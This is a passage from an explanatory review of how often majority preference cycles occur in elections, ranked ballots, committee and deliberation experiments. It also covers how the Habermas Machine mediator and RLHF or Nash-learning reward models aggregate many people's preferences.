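A sample of about 1,700 people can differ from the electorate, so Barbaro and Kurella also measured how much their results depended on who answered. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the original size from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once (a method called bootstrapping), and looked for cycles in each sample. No sample contained a cycle in 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones. Cycles were most frequent in Iceland's 2003 election (11 percent of samples), Peru's 2011 parliamentary election (18 percent) and the Peruvian presidential election of the same year (26 percent). Adding random noise to every rating gave similar results.

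The Peruvian cycle may not be real. Some of the surveys include weights that correct for underrepresented groups of voters. With these weights, none of the 10,000 samples for Peru's presidential election had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97 percent of them. But weights exist for only some elections, and for Croatia's 2007 election they had the opposite effect, producing cycles in 11 percent of samples.

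Barbaro and Kurella also checked every set of three parties or candidates within each election. Of the 8,099 sets, five (0.06 percent) had a cycle, whereas random rankings would produce about 700. In four of the five, all three parties or candidates lost to a Condorcet winner, so those cycles would matter only to someone who wanted a complete ranking.

### Why cycles are rare among parties

Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare mainly because people tend to like a party less the further it is from them on a left–right scale. In their data, this distance accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. Almost every possible ranking occurs in a large survey, so preferences are not exactly single-peaked. But of any three parties, the middle one is usually the last choice of relatively few people, which is enough to make cycles unlikely.

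The Dutch election of 2017 had the closest three-way contest in the study, between GroenLinks on the left, D66 in the centre and the conservative VVD on the right. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) gives the number of respondents with each ranking. D66 beat the VVD 342–327 and GroenLinks 309–274, and the VVD beat GroenLinks 376–368. Among respondents who ranked one party alone in last place, 268 put the VVD there, 250 put GroenLinks and only 125 put D66.

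With margins this small, a new sample could easily reverse any one result. A cycle would form if the VVD beat D66 and lost to GroenLinks, reversing both of its results. But of the 368 people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD, 268 also prefer D66 to the VVD. A sample with more of these people helps GroenLinks to beat the VVD but also strengthens D66's win over the VVD, so the two reversals seldom happen together. A cycle would also form if GroenLinks beat D66 and the other two results stayed the same, but that is even less likely. Barbaro and Kurella treat the overall chance of a cycle as negligible, but a rough calculation from their counts puts it at about 3 percent, which is low for three such close contests.

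A single left–right line is still too simple. Barbaro and Kurella used factor analysis to estimate how many underlying scales are needed to account for people's ratings. The estimate was three in 49 percent of elections and two in another 34 percent. The rarity of cycles is compatible with Plott's and McKelvey's results on instability in several dimensions, because those results apply when people can propose any point in the space, whereas the respondents compared at most nine parties.

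Differences in general popularity also help to prevent cycles. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, used 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people gave politicians scores from −5 to 5. Majority preferences formed a cycle in 206 of 181,579 sets of three politicians, or about 0.11 percent. Among the 41,512 pairs of politicians whose median scores differed, the one with the lower median won the head-to-head comparison only 213 times, and never when the gap was more than one point. Every majority cycle must include at least one win by a politician whose median is no higher than the loser's, because medians cannot form a cycle. Such wins are rare unless the two politicians are almost equally popular.

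This may explain why cycles are also rare where there is no obvious political spectrum. Song cites Nicholas Mattei's study of Netflix users' ratings, in which about 0.05 percent of three-film comparisons had a cycle. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built 7,582 "elections" from sources such as sports results, music charts and university rankings, and found that most had a Condorcet winner. They also cite earlier work showing that most real elections are far from single-peaked, so exact agreement on a line cannot explain why cycles are rare.

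### Ranked ballots

Some places ask voters to rank candidates, which makes it possible to look for cycles in votes that counted. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined four large collections of ranked ballots while testing a new voting rule:

| Ballots | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
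| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

(The averages for online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.)

The two American exceptions were close local elections. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight people had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 people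 had moved him above Manigo. Breaking the cycle among the three equal blocs of a million would take far more changed ballots.

Cycles in Scottish council elections often matter less, because most wards elect several councillors. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, three candidates formed a cycle, and each of them beat each of the other five candidates head to head. The ward had three seats, and those three candidates won them.

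Ranked ballots can be incomplete, a problem that the survey ratings largely avoid. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) explains that Scottish voters need not rank every candidate. If a voter ranks only two of eight candidates, we cannot tell how that person would compare the other six. A recorded majority may therefore reflect the views of a fairly small part of the electorate, and fuller ballots might reveal a cycle or remove one.

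More than a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, but with only a few dozen voters, the reason can often be a tie rather than a cycle. If a large electorate ranked nine alternatives at random, it would have no Condorcet winner about 45 percent of the time, even without ties. The polls also show that results for public elections do not necessarily apply to a small group choosing from a long list.

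### Cases where researchers have found cycles

Earlier studies found cycles more often. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, describes a review by Adrian Van Deemen that found cycles in 9 to 10 percent of 265 collective choices. Van Deemen concluded that the evidence could neither confirm nor refute the claim that cycles matter in practice. Part of the difference from the later figures is probably due to how the cases were chosen. A researcher who suspects a cycle has a good reason to write about that decision, whereas Barbaro and Kurella used every election for which they had suitable data.

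Barbaro and Kurella name only two national elections in which earlier work probably revealed a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports the Danish cycle, found in a poll that compared possible prime ministers in pairs. This is good evidence that a large population can have cyclic preferences. But Danes do not elect their prime minister directly, and *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) describes such data as hypothetical and of modest relevance.

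The evidence for 2016 is weaker than Barbaro and Kurella's description suggests. In *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, Potthoff and Munger (2021) used survey ratings of the four main candidates and found that there may have been no clear Condorcet winner, but also that the Libertarian Gary Johnson may have been one. Their firmer finding is that Donald Trump would apparently have lost to each of the other three. Barbaro and Kurella could not check this election with their own data, because their American surveys usually asked for ratings of only two presidential candidates.

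A poll of 355 Republicans in spring 2015, before Trump entered the race, also contained a cycle. Scott Walker beat Jeb Bush 46% to 42%, Bush beat Ted Cruz 49% to 40%, and Cruz beat Walker 41% to 36%. Kurrild-Klitgaard calculates that none of these differences was statistically significant, so the cycle may have been due to chance in who answered the poll.

Two analyses of Romania's 2009 presidential election have different results. Warren Smith combined campaign polls on pairs of candidates and concluded, with more than 99 percent confidence, that there was at least one cycle. In one, Crin Antonescu beat Traian Băsescu, Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană, and Geoană beat Antonescu. But Barbaro and Kurella, using a survey, list Geoană as the Condorcet winner, although Băsescu beat him by 50.3 to 49.7 percent in the actual runoff, the only pairing that the whole electorate voted on. Neither the polls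 nor the survey can settle a contest that close. Smith's polls were also spread over the campaign, so changing opinions could have created the appearance of a cycle.

In *The Core of the Party System*, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) tested 1,176 parties in 196 election surveys and could reject the hypothesis that a party was a Condorcet winner in about 93 percent of cases. That leaves about 83 parties, so at most 42 percent of the surveys could have had a Condorcet winner, which conflicts with the finding that almost every election has one. However, a party that ties with a rival is not a Condorcet winner even if no party beats it, and according to Barbaro and Kurella, Desai and Kalandrakis could identify at least one undefeated party in every election. Desai and Kalandrakis's results are therefore not evidence that cycles are common.

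Legislatures and councils may be more prone to cycles than electorates. William Riker, the political scientist who did the most to find real examples, identified an early one in congressional votes on amendments. A 1996 study by Noël Vergunst identified a probable cycle in the Dutch parliament's decision about a nuclear power station. Kurrild-Klitgaard also describes research by Malthe Munkøe on how Danish councils chose their mayors after the 2009 local elections. In four of 97 cases, the parties' preferences for mayor were probably cyclic, and the negotiations were unstable.

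A plausible reason for the difference is that a few parties bargaining with each other lack the many small, partly independent differences that tend to make a large population roughly symmetrical. Politicians can also design alternatives to divide their opponents. Riker gave examples of "killer amendments", which people add to a proposal so that some of its supporters will turn against it.

### How parties and ballots narrow the choice

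All the election data concern short lists of parties or candidates that voters did not draw up themselves. A party combines positions on many issues into one package, and voters may have only five packages to choose from. Someone who agrees with one party about taxes and another about immigration cannot rank that combination if no party offers it. Politicians also decide which parties to form and which candidates to nominate, partly by guessing who could win. So even if there are no majority cycles among the options on the ballot, there could be many among the policies that nobody put forward.

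Longer lists also contain more sets of three alternatives that could form a cycle. A list of 20 has 1,140. If each set were as likely to be cyclic as the sets of parties in Barbaro and Kurella's data, a list of 20 would have 0.7 three-way cycles on average. Most of these cycles would probably be below the top, so the group would usually still have a winner, but it could not count on a consistent majority ranking of all 20. The rate for policies could be higher or lower than for parties, since people may rely less on a left–right scale when they compare specific measures.

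Ratings also cannot reveal cycles within one person's preferences. Anyone who gives three parties scores of 7, 5 and 2 has a transitive ranking by definition. If the same person compared the parties two at a time, perhaps thinking about a different issue each time, the answers might form a cycle.

The list of issues can also change. Riker thought that the most common form of political manipulation was to introduce an issue that breaks up an existing majority. The best-known example is Abraham Lincoln, who may have ended the Democrats' dominance by putting slavery on the political agenda. A survey after an election records preferences only among the alternatives that remained, so it cannot show whether another issue or candidate would have beaten the winner, or whether a politician kept that alternative off the ballot to prevent this.

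### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker used social choice theory to argue that the idea of a popular will is untenable. Every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, and different methods can produce different results from the same preferences. Riker added that we usually do not know when a result depends as much on the method as on what people want. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Riker also believed that cycles were almost universal and that we fail to notice them because we lack information about people's rankings. If so, elections cannot carry out the will of the people. Riker wrote instead that "the function of voting is to control officials, and no more."

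Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003), partly by challenging the historical cases. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Mackie and other critics objected that many of these examples were anecdotal or weak, and often relied on speculation about what people had preferred. Kurrild-Klitgaard defends Riker's approach but accepts that most of the examples lacked hard data and depended on hypotheses about preferences. This is a serious problem for cases such as Lincoln's, because nobody surveyed voters' rankings at the time.

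Mackie's criticism removes much of the evidence for frequent cycles, but it doesn't show that those cycles didn't occur. Researchers now have full rankings from hundreds of thousands of survey respondents and from nearly 2,000 ranked-ballot elections, and cycles hardly ever appear in them. If cycles were nearly universal and merely hidden, these rankings should have revealed them. This supports Mackie against Riker about elections with a short list of parties or candidates. It tells us much less about votes in Congress and other legislatures, where many of Riker's cases come from and where members' full rankings are still hard to obtain.

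Riker's claim that results depend on the voting method can hold without cycles, and the new data partly support it. In Barbaro and Kurella's study, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in 61 percent of elections under proportional representation, compared with 82 percent under mixed systems. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010 with about 7 percent of the vote. In Switzerland in 2011, the Swiss People's Party won the most votes but would have lost to every other party head-to-head. Todd and Volić note that in Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten both of his rivals head-to-head, but instant-runoff voting eliminated him first because he had the fewest first choices.

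However, these examples mostly show the effect of relying on first choices. When Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda rule to the full rankings, its winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 percent of elections. When two such different rules select the same party, it is hard to dismiss the result as a product of the method. This agreement doesn't show that there is a popular will on every question, but it is enough to reject Riker's view that voting can only remove officials. In the other elections, about one in fifteen, the two rules give different results, and people have to choose between majority support and a high average rank.

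## Experiments with committees and deliberating groups

Election surveys show how people rank the parties on offer, but not what would happen if a group could propose any position it liked, or if its members talked before voting. Experiments can test both. In some, researchers pay people to want particular outcomes and watch them decide as a committee. In others, they ask people for their real preferences before and after a discussion.

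### Committees with paid preferences

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott asked committees of five to choose a point on a plane by majority vote. Each member had a private chart showing how much money they would receive for each point, so the researchers knew everyone's preferences. Each member's payment was highest at one point and fell in every direction from it. Members could propose any point, and the committee kept voting until a majority agreed to stop. Members could not pay each other for votes.

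Some committees had a stable point, one that no majority would give up for any other. These committees chose points close to it, and the stable point predicted their choices better than any of the rival theories that Fiorina and Plott took from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. Other committees had no stable point, so by McKelvey's theorem a series of majority votes could have led them to almost any point in the plane. Their choices still clustered in one part of it, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether some undiscovered theory would explain this.

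Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) took up that suggestion in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*. Their candidate was the uncovered set, the central region described in the section on positions in a space. They estimated this set for the classic experiments and found that most of the committees' choices lay inside it. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues then ran new experiments with groups of five, who decided by computer, and groups of 35, who used paper. Nearly all the choices lay in or near the uncovered set, and when people's preferences changed, the set moved and the choices moved with it. But the groups did not necessarily settle on one point, because majorities could still replace one position in the set with another.

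The groups of 35 are better evidence about large populations. With five members, the uncovered set can take up much of the space between their favourite points, so a committee looking for a reasonable compromise would often choose an outcome inside it. The set usually shrinks as a group grows, so outcomes are less likely to match the prediction by accident.

Self-interest may not fully explain these results. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), each committee had one of two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott's experiments and made a series of decisions instead of one. In committees with a stable point, choices gradually moved away from it, though committees without a stable point were no less stable than those with one.

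One possible reason is that a stable point can be very unfair. In an earlier example, five voters had favourite points at (0, 0), (−200, 0), (300, 0), (0, 100) and (0, −400). The stable point, (0, 0), is the first voter's favourite but is 400 units from the fifth voter's. Moving to (0, −100) would reduce the largest distance to about 316, but it would make everyone except the fifth voter worse off. If the voters cared only about their own payments, they would reject the move 4–1, but they might accept it if they also disliked large inequalities.

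The Cologne Center for Comparative Politics' *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science* describes experiments that tested this explanation by varying how fair the available positions were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. The results strongly supported the idea that concern for others affects what committees choose. Such concern might make large populations easier to satisfy than spatial models imply, although people may care less about millions of strangers than about four fellow committee members.

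### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The payments fixed everyone's preferences in these experiments, so the committees could reach decisions but their members could not come to want the same thing. In an ordinary discussion, people can change their minds and may come to agree on the answer, which political scientists call substantive agreement. Or they may agree only on what the dispute is about, which the philosopher Christian List calls meta-agreement.

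*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates meta-agreement with sources of electricity. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and natural gas is in between on both. If everyone sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, some will rank coal first, some gas and some wind, but nobody has a reason to rank gas last. Their preferences are then single-peaked, so majority voting cannot produce a cycle, however much they disagree about what to build.

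List and colleagues looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the interview questions again. The nine polls covered 13 issues, and between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five alternatives on each.

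List and colleagues measured how close a group is to single-peakedness with S, the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked on the same left-to-right order of the alternatives. S has a minimum above zero that depends on the number of alternatives. Any ranking of k alternatives without ties is single-peaked on 2^(k−1) of the k! possible orders, so an order picked at random fits an average of 2^(k−1)/k! of the group, and the best order must fit at least that share. The minimum is 67 percent for three alternatives, 33 percent for four and 13 percent for five. Three equal blocs that rank ABC, BCA and CAB score 67 percent even though their majority preferences form a cycle.

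The average values of S were:

| Issues | Public attention before the poll | Alternatives | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy in Texas (six polls); sharing tax revenue in New Haven | Low | 4 | 49% | 63% |
| Goals for electricity supply in Texas (three polls) | Moderate | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| Australian republic; British monarchy; New Haven airport | High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

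The biggest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. The alternatives on that question have an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The biggest fall, from 83 to 78 percent, was on whether Australia should become a republic.

List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed the well-known issues, so a weekend of discussion added little. However, S had plenty of room to rise on these issues. Before the discussion, it was only 27 percent of the way from its minimum to perfect single-peakedness, hardly more than the 23 percent for the least-known issues. There were also only three well-known issues, and six of the seven least-known ones concerned electricity policy in Texas, so something other than public attention may explain the difference.

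Knowledge seems to matter too. List and colleagues divided the participants in most of the polls by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by an average of 15 percentage points among the better informed and 5 points among the rest. On the three well-known issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest. This fits the idea that learning aligns people's preferences, but the better informed may also have differed in other ways, such as in their interest in politics.

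The New Haven poll provides better evidence that discussion itself has an effect. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, most or all of the rise in S for tax sharing occurred over the period that included the group's discussion of it.

Discussion reduced agreement on first choices for nine of the 13 issues. In the poll for the utility company SWEPCO, 69 percent of those with a clear first choice initially preferred new wind or solar plants. Afterwards 29 percent did, while 51 percent put energy conservation first. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a first choice fell from 52 to 37 percent, while S rose from 40.5 to 55.6 percent.

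These polls measured substantive agreement directly but meta-agreement only indirectly. S describes a pattern in people's rankings, not how they understand the issue, and people could produce the same pattern by copying politicians they support. The polls also cannot show that discussion removes cycles, because all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion.

On eight of the issues, however, the Condorcet winner changed. The Australian participants began by favouring a republic with a directly elected president and ended by favouring one whose president is appointed by parliament. People who did not attend still favoured direct election when the researchers interviewed them again. A population's collective position can therefore depend on whether people have had a chance to study the question, even if there is no cycle and the voting rule stays the same.

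### How discussion can create a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to show that discussion can also make group preferences less coherent. Simulated participants start with random rankings of three alternatives and take turns to announce them. After each announcement, everyone else moves to the ranking r that minimises

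b × (distance from their own ranking to r)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the announced ranking to r)².

Rafiee Rad and Roy found that when people give a high weight to their own opinion (b, between 0 and 1), discussion tends to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated the simulations with 51 people and no ties in their rankings. No cycles remained after the discussion if b was below 0.73. When b was between about 0.73 and 0.85, and the distance between two rankings was the number of pairs they order differently, some groups that began without a cycle ended with one.

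A calculation with b = 0.8 shows how this can happen:

1. Someone who ranks ABC hears BCA, which disagrees about two pairs. Keeping ABC gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, and changing one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 1² = 1. The lower number is better, so this person does not move.
2. The same person hears CBA, which disagrees about all three pairs. Keeping ABC gives 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, and changing one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6. This person now changes one pair.
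3. People therefore respond only to the exact opposite of their own ranking, and nobody moves again once no two people hold opposite rankings. At most three of the six rankings can then remain, and they may be ABC, BCA and CAB.

As Sahrani points out, these simulated people exchange rankings without giving reasons, and nothing in the simulation represents what the dispute is about. Open-minded people move towards the same answer, so cycles disappear. The simulations therefore cannot test whether real discussion produces meta-agreement, but they show that compromise between individuals does not necessarily make the group coherent.

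Sahrani also built a model in which people exchange views about policies and about where the candidates stand on them. These exchanges made cycles rarer. But when Sahrani tested the model's predictions about policy opinions on 247 participants in the America in One Room experiment, each person's original opinions predicted their final ones better than the model did, and the model predicted too much agreement.

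The order of speaking can also affect the result. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups of up to 99. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was closest, or tied for closest, to the final majority ranking 35 to 37 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for an ordinary participant. In large groups, the participant whose opinion carried the most weight had almost no advantage unless they also spoke first. Whoever chooses the first speaker may therefore have some of the power of someone who sets the order of votes. Dividing people into many small groups, as deliberative polls do, at least prevents one speaker from influencing everyone.

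### The Habermas Machine

Weekends of moderated discussion would be very expensive for millions of people. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system to do a mediator's work in writing. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with a small group as follows:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a social or political question.
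2. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts.
4. People rank the drafts and criticise the winner. The system then revises it, and they rank the new versions.

The Schulze method compares chains of majority wins, where a chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest win. In the nine-person cycle from earlier sections, the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 3, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 1, so A ranks above C and the full ranking is ABC. The method always gives a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, but like the Kemeny rule it violates independence.

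The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but not after sharing opinions alone. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

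*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen relationships between the people deliberating. This is a fair concern, since participants dealt with the machine instead of talking to each other and may have learned to accept a text without learning to understand their opponents. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

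The study measured substantive agreement by asking whether people endorsed a statement and whether their views moved closer together. Endorsement alone can be misleading, because people on both sides of a dispute about the voting age could accept a statement that young people's maturity must be weighed against their right to a say, without coming any closer to agreeing on an age. The study did not test whether people's rankings of the possible policies became more single-peaked.

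The study also used small groups. A million people in groups of five would produce 200,000 statements, many of them probably incompatible, and someone would still need a rule for combining them.

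## AI systems trained on many people's preferences

Developers of AI chatbots already combine the preferences of many people, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on these choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people picked. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

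Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which an answer with score r beats one with score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The formula treats disagreement as random error around a single scale of quality. When people actually want different things, fitting the formula amounts to choosing an aggregation rule, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule is Borda's. The result assumes a single prompt, unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score:

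1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual share. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit.
2. An answer's average share of wins against random opponents is its Borda score divided by a constant.
3. Every answer faces the same pool of opponents, so an answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted share of wins. The scores therefore rank answers in the same order as the Borda rule.

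Suppose 60 people rank three answers ABC and 40 rank them BCA, as in an earlier example. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent (40 percent of those against A and all of those against C), and C wins 20 percent. With A's score set at 0, the reward model's best fit gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model then predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time, although only 40 percent of people prefer B to A.

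Training can magnify such differences. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and k is how strongly the developer makes training favor high scores. If A and B were equally likely at first and k is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Each pair then counts as entirely won or entirely lost, so the scores follow Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, that puts A first. If three equal blocs rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, both methods give all three answers the same score, and training leaves their probabilities unchanged. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a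 2025 paper, proves that a reward model can reproduce people's majority preferences over a set of answers only if those preferences contain no cycle.

### Near-duplicate answers

Adding near-copies of an alternative can change the winner under the Borda rule, as an earlier example showed. In an election, somebody would have to nominate the copies on purpose, but a language model often produces them simply by giving the same answer in slightly different words. Borda scores can then depend on how many paraphrases of each answer are in the sample.

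Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. With these weights, adding a near-copy hardly changes the other scores. But someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" are close in wording but opposite in meaning.

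### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text and cannot set each score separately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example. If three answers have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a score proportional to that feature can rank them only in that order or its reverse, which rules out four of the six possible rankings.

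Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that this restriction can make a reward model prefer B to A when every single person prefers A to B. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with a small example, which works with these numbers:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the person | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
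| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

Only one person is involved, who values feature 1 at 0.5 per unit and feature 2 at 1 per unit, and so ranks the answers A, C, B. The score is a weighted sum of the two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on feature 1, because that widens A's lead in two of the three comparisons, so C scores below B.

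Disagreement between people has much the same effect as the limit on the weights. If some people prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a big gap between the two scores fits one group badly, so the weights stay small. The fit then depends mostly on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features, and it can rank two options with similar features in the wrong order even if everyone agrees on which is better.

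Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, whether they are polynomials of any fixed degree or certain simple neural networks. Choosing the comparisons carefully may work better. If they cover all directions in feature space evenly and the options in each pair differ by the same amount, a linear reward model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it may still contradict majorities.

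Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a small correction to each answer's score, so that the scores match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Developers cannot apply these corrections to new answers, so a second version of the method also reduces errors in the uncorrected scores. On a set of real judgements, it violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 percent less often than standard fitting.

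Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity becomes unlikely as the number of people grows. They think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. But a few dissenters among a million people hardly change the best fit, so a reward model can also reverse a preference that almost everybody shares.

### What one comparison per person can hide

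If half of a population picks A over B, the people may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this limitation can reduce welfare. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person picks an answer with utility u over one with utility v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))). The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more.

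A numerical version of the main example uses β = 10. Suppose 4.8 percent of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group almost always picks A. The others barely care, so they pick A about 47.5 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons with each rival. All the other pairs are evenly split too, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A provides about five times as much average utility as any of them.

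Distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to what a method secures, therefore cannot be below 5 for any method when β is 10 and there are many possible answers. The limits for different values of β are:

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Proven limit for RLHF when nothing restricts the training |
|---|---|---|---|
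| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Unlike the limits for ordinary rankings described earlier, these limits do not grow with the number of alternatives. The randomness in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, because people who hardly care choose less consistently. But using this information requires assuming that the same difference in utility makes everyone equally consistent, which is another interpersonal comparison.

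The limit for RLHF no longer holds when developers keep the language model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and nearly all comparisons involve C, the most popular. The reward model then mostly reflects how A and B do against C, and hardly reflects how they compare with each other. A tiny minority that loves B can give it a slightly better record against C than A has, even though A is worth far more on average. If the original model almost never writes C, keeping the trained model close to it keeps C rare, and the trained model ends up writing B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and can even be unlimited if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways.

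Asking each person more than one question would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions, to work out how many people hold each type of preference. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can also train a language model on pairwise preferences without a reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, two models answer the same prompts, and each is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The target is a model that no rival can beat on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that this target is a maximal lottery over all texts up to a maximum length. If one answer beats all others, the target model always gives it, and if preferences form a cycle, it varies its answers.

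Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, including when developers limit how far the model may move. For β = 10, the proof goes as follows:

1. The chance that an answer worth u beats one worth v exceeds one half by at most about 2.5u − 0.5v.
2. The Nash-trained model wins at least half the time against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility.
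3. Let N be the average utility of the Nash-trained model and W that of the best rival. Averaging the bound in step 1 over people and answers gives 2.5N − 0.5W ≥ 0, so N is at least a fifth of W.

This worst-case guarantee applies to the exact target, which developers can only approximate by training a model against versions of itself. Nash learning also only partly solves the problem of duplicates. Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change a maximal lottery, no matter how small the differences are.

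### Tests on real preferences

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested several methods on real choices about which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated how much total welfare each method would provide compared with choosing between the two options at random.

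One method was random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of a randomly drawn person. It lost this share of the greatest possible gain in welfare:

| Decision | Average majority margin (from 0 to 1) | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
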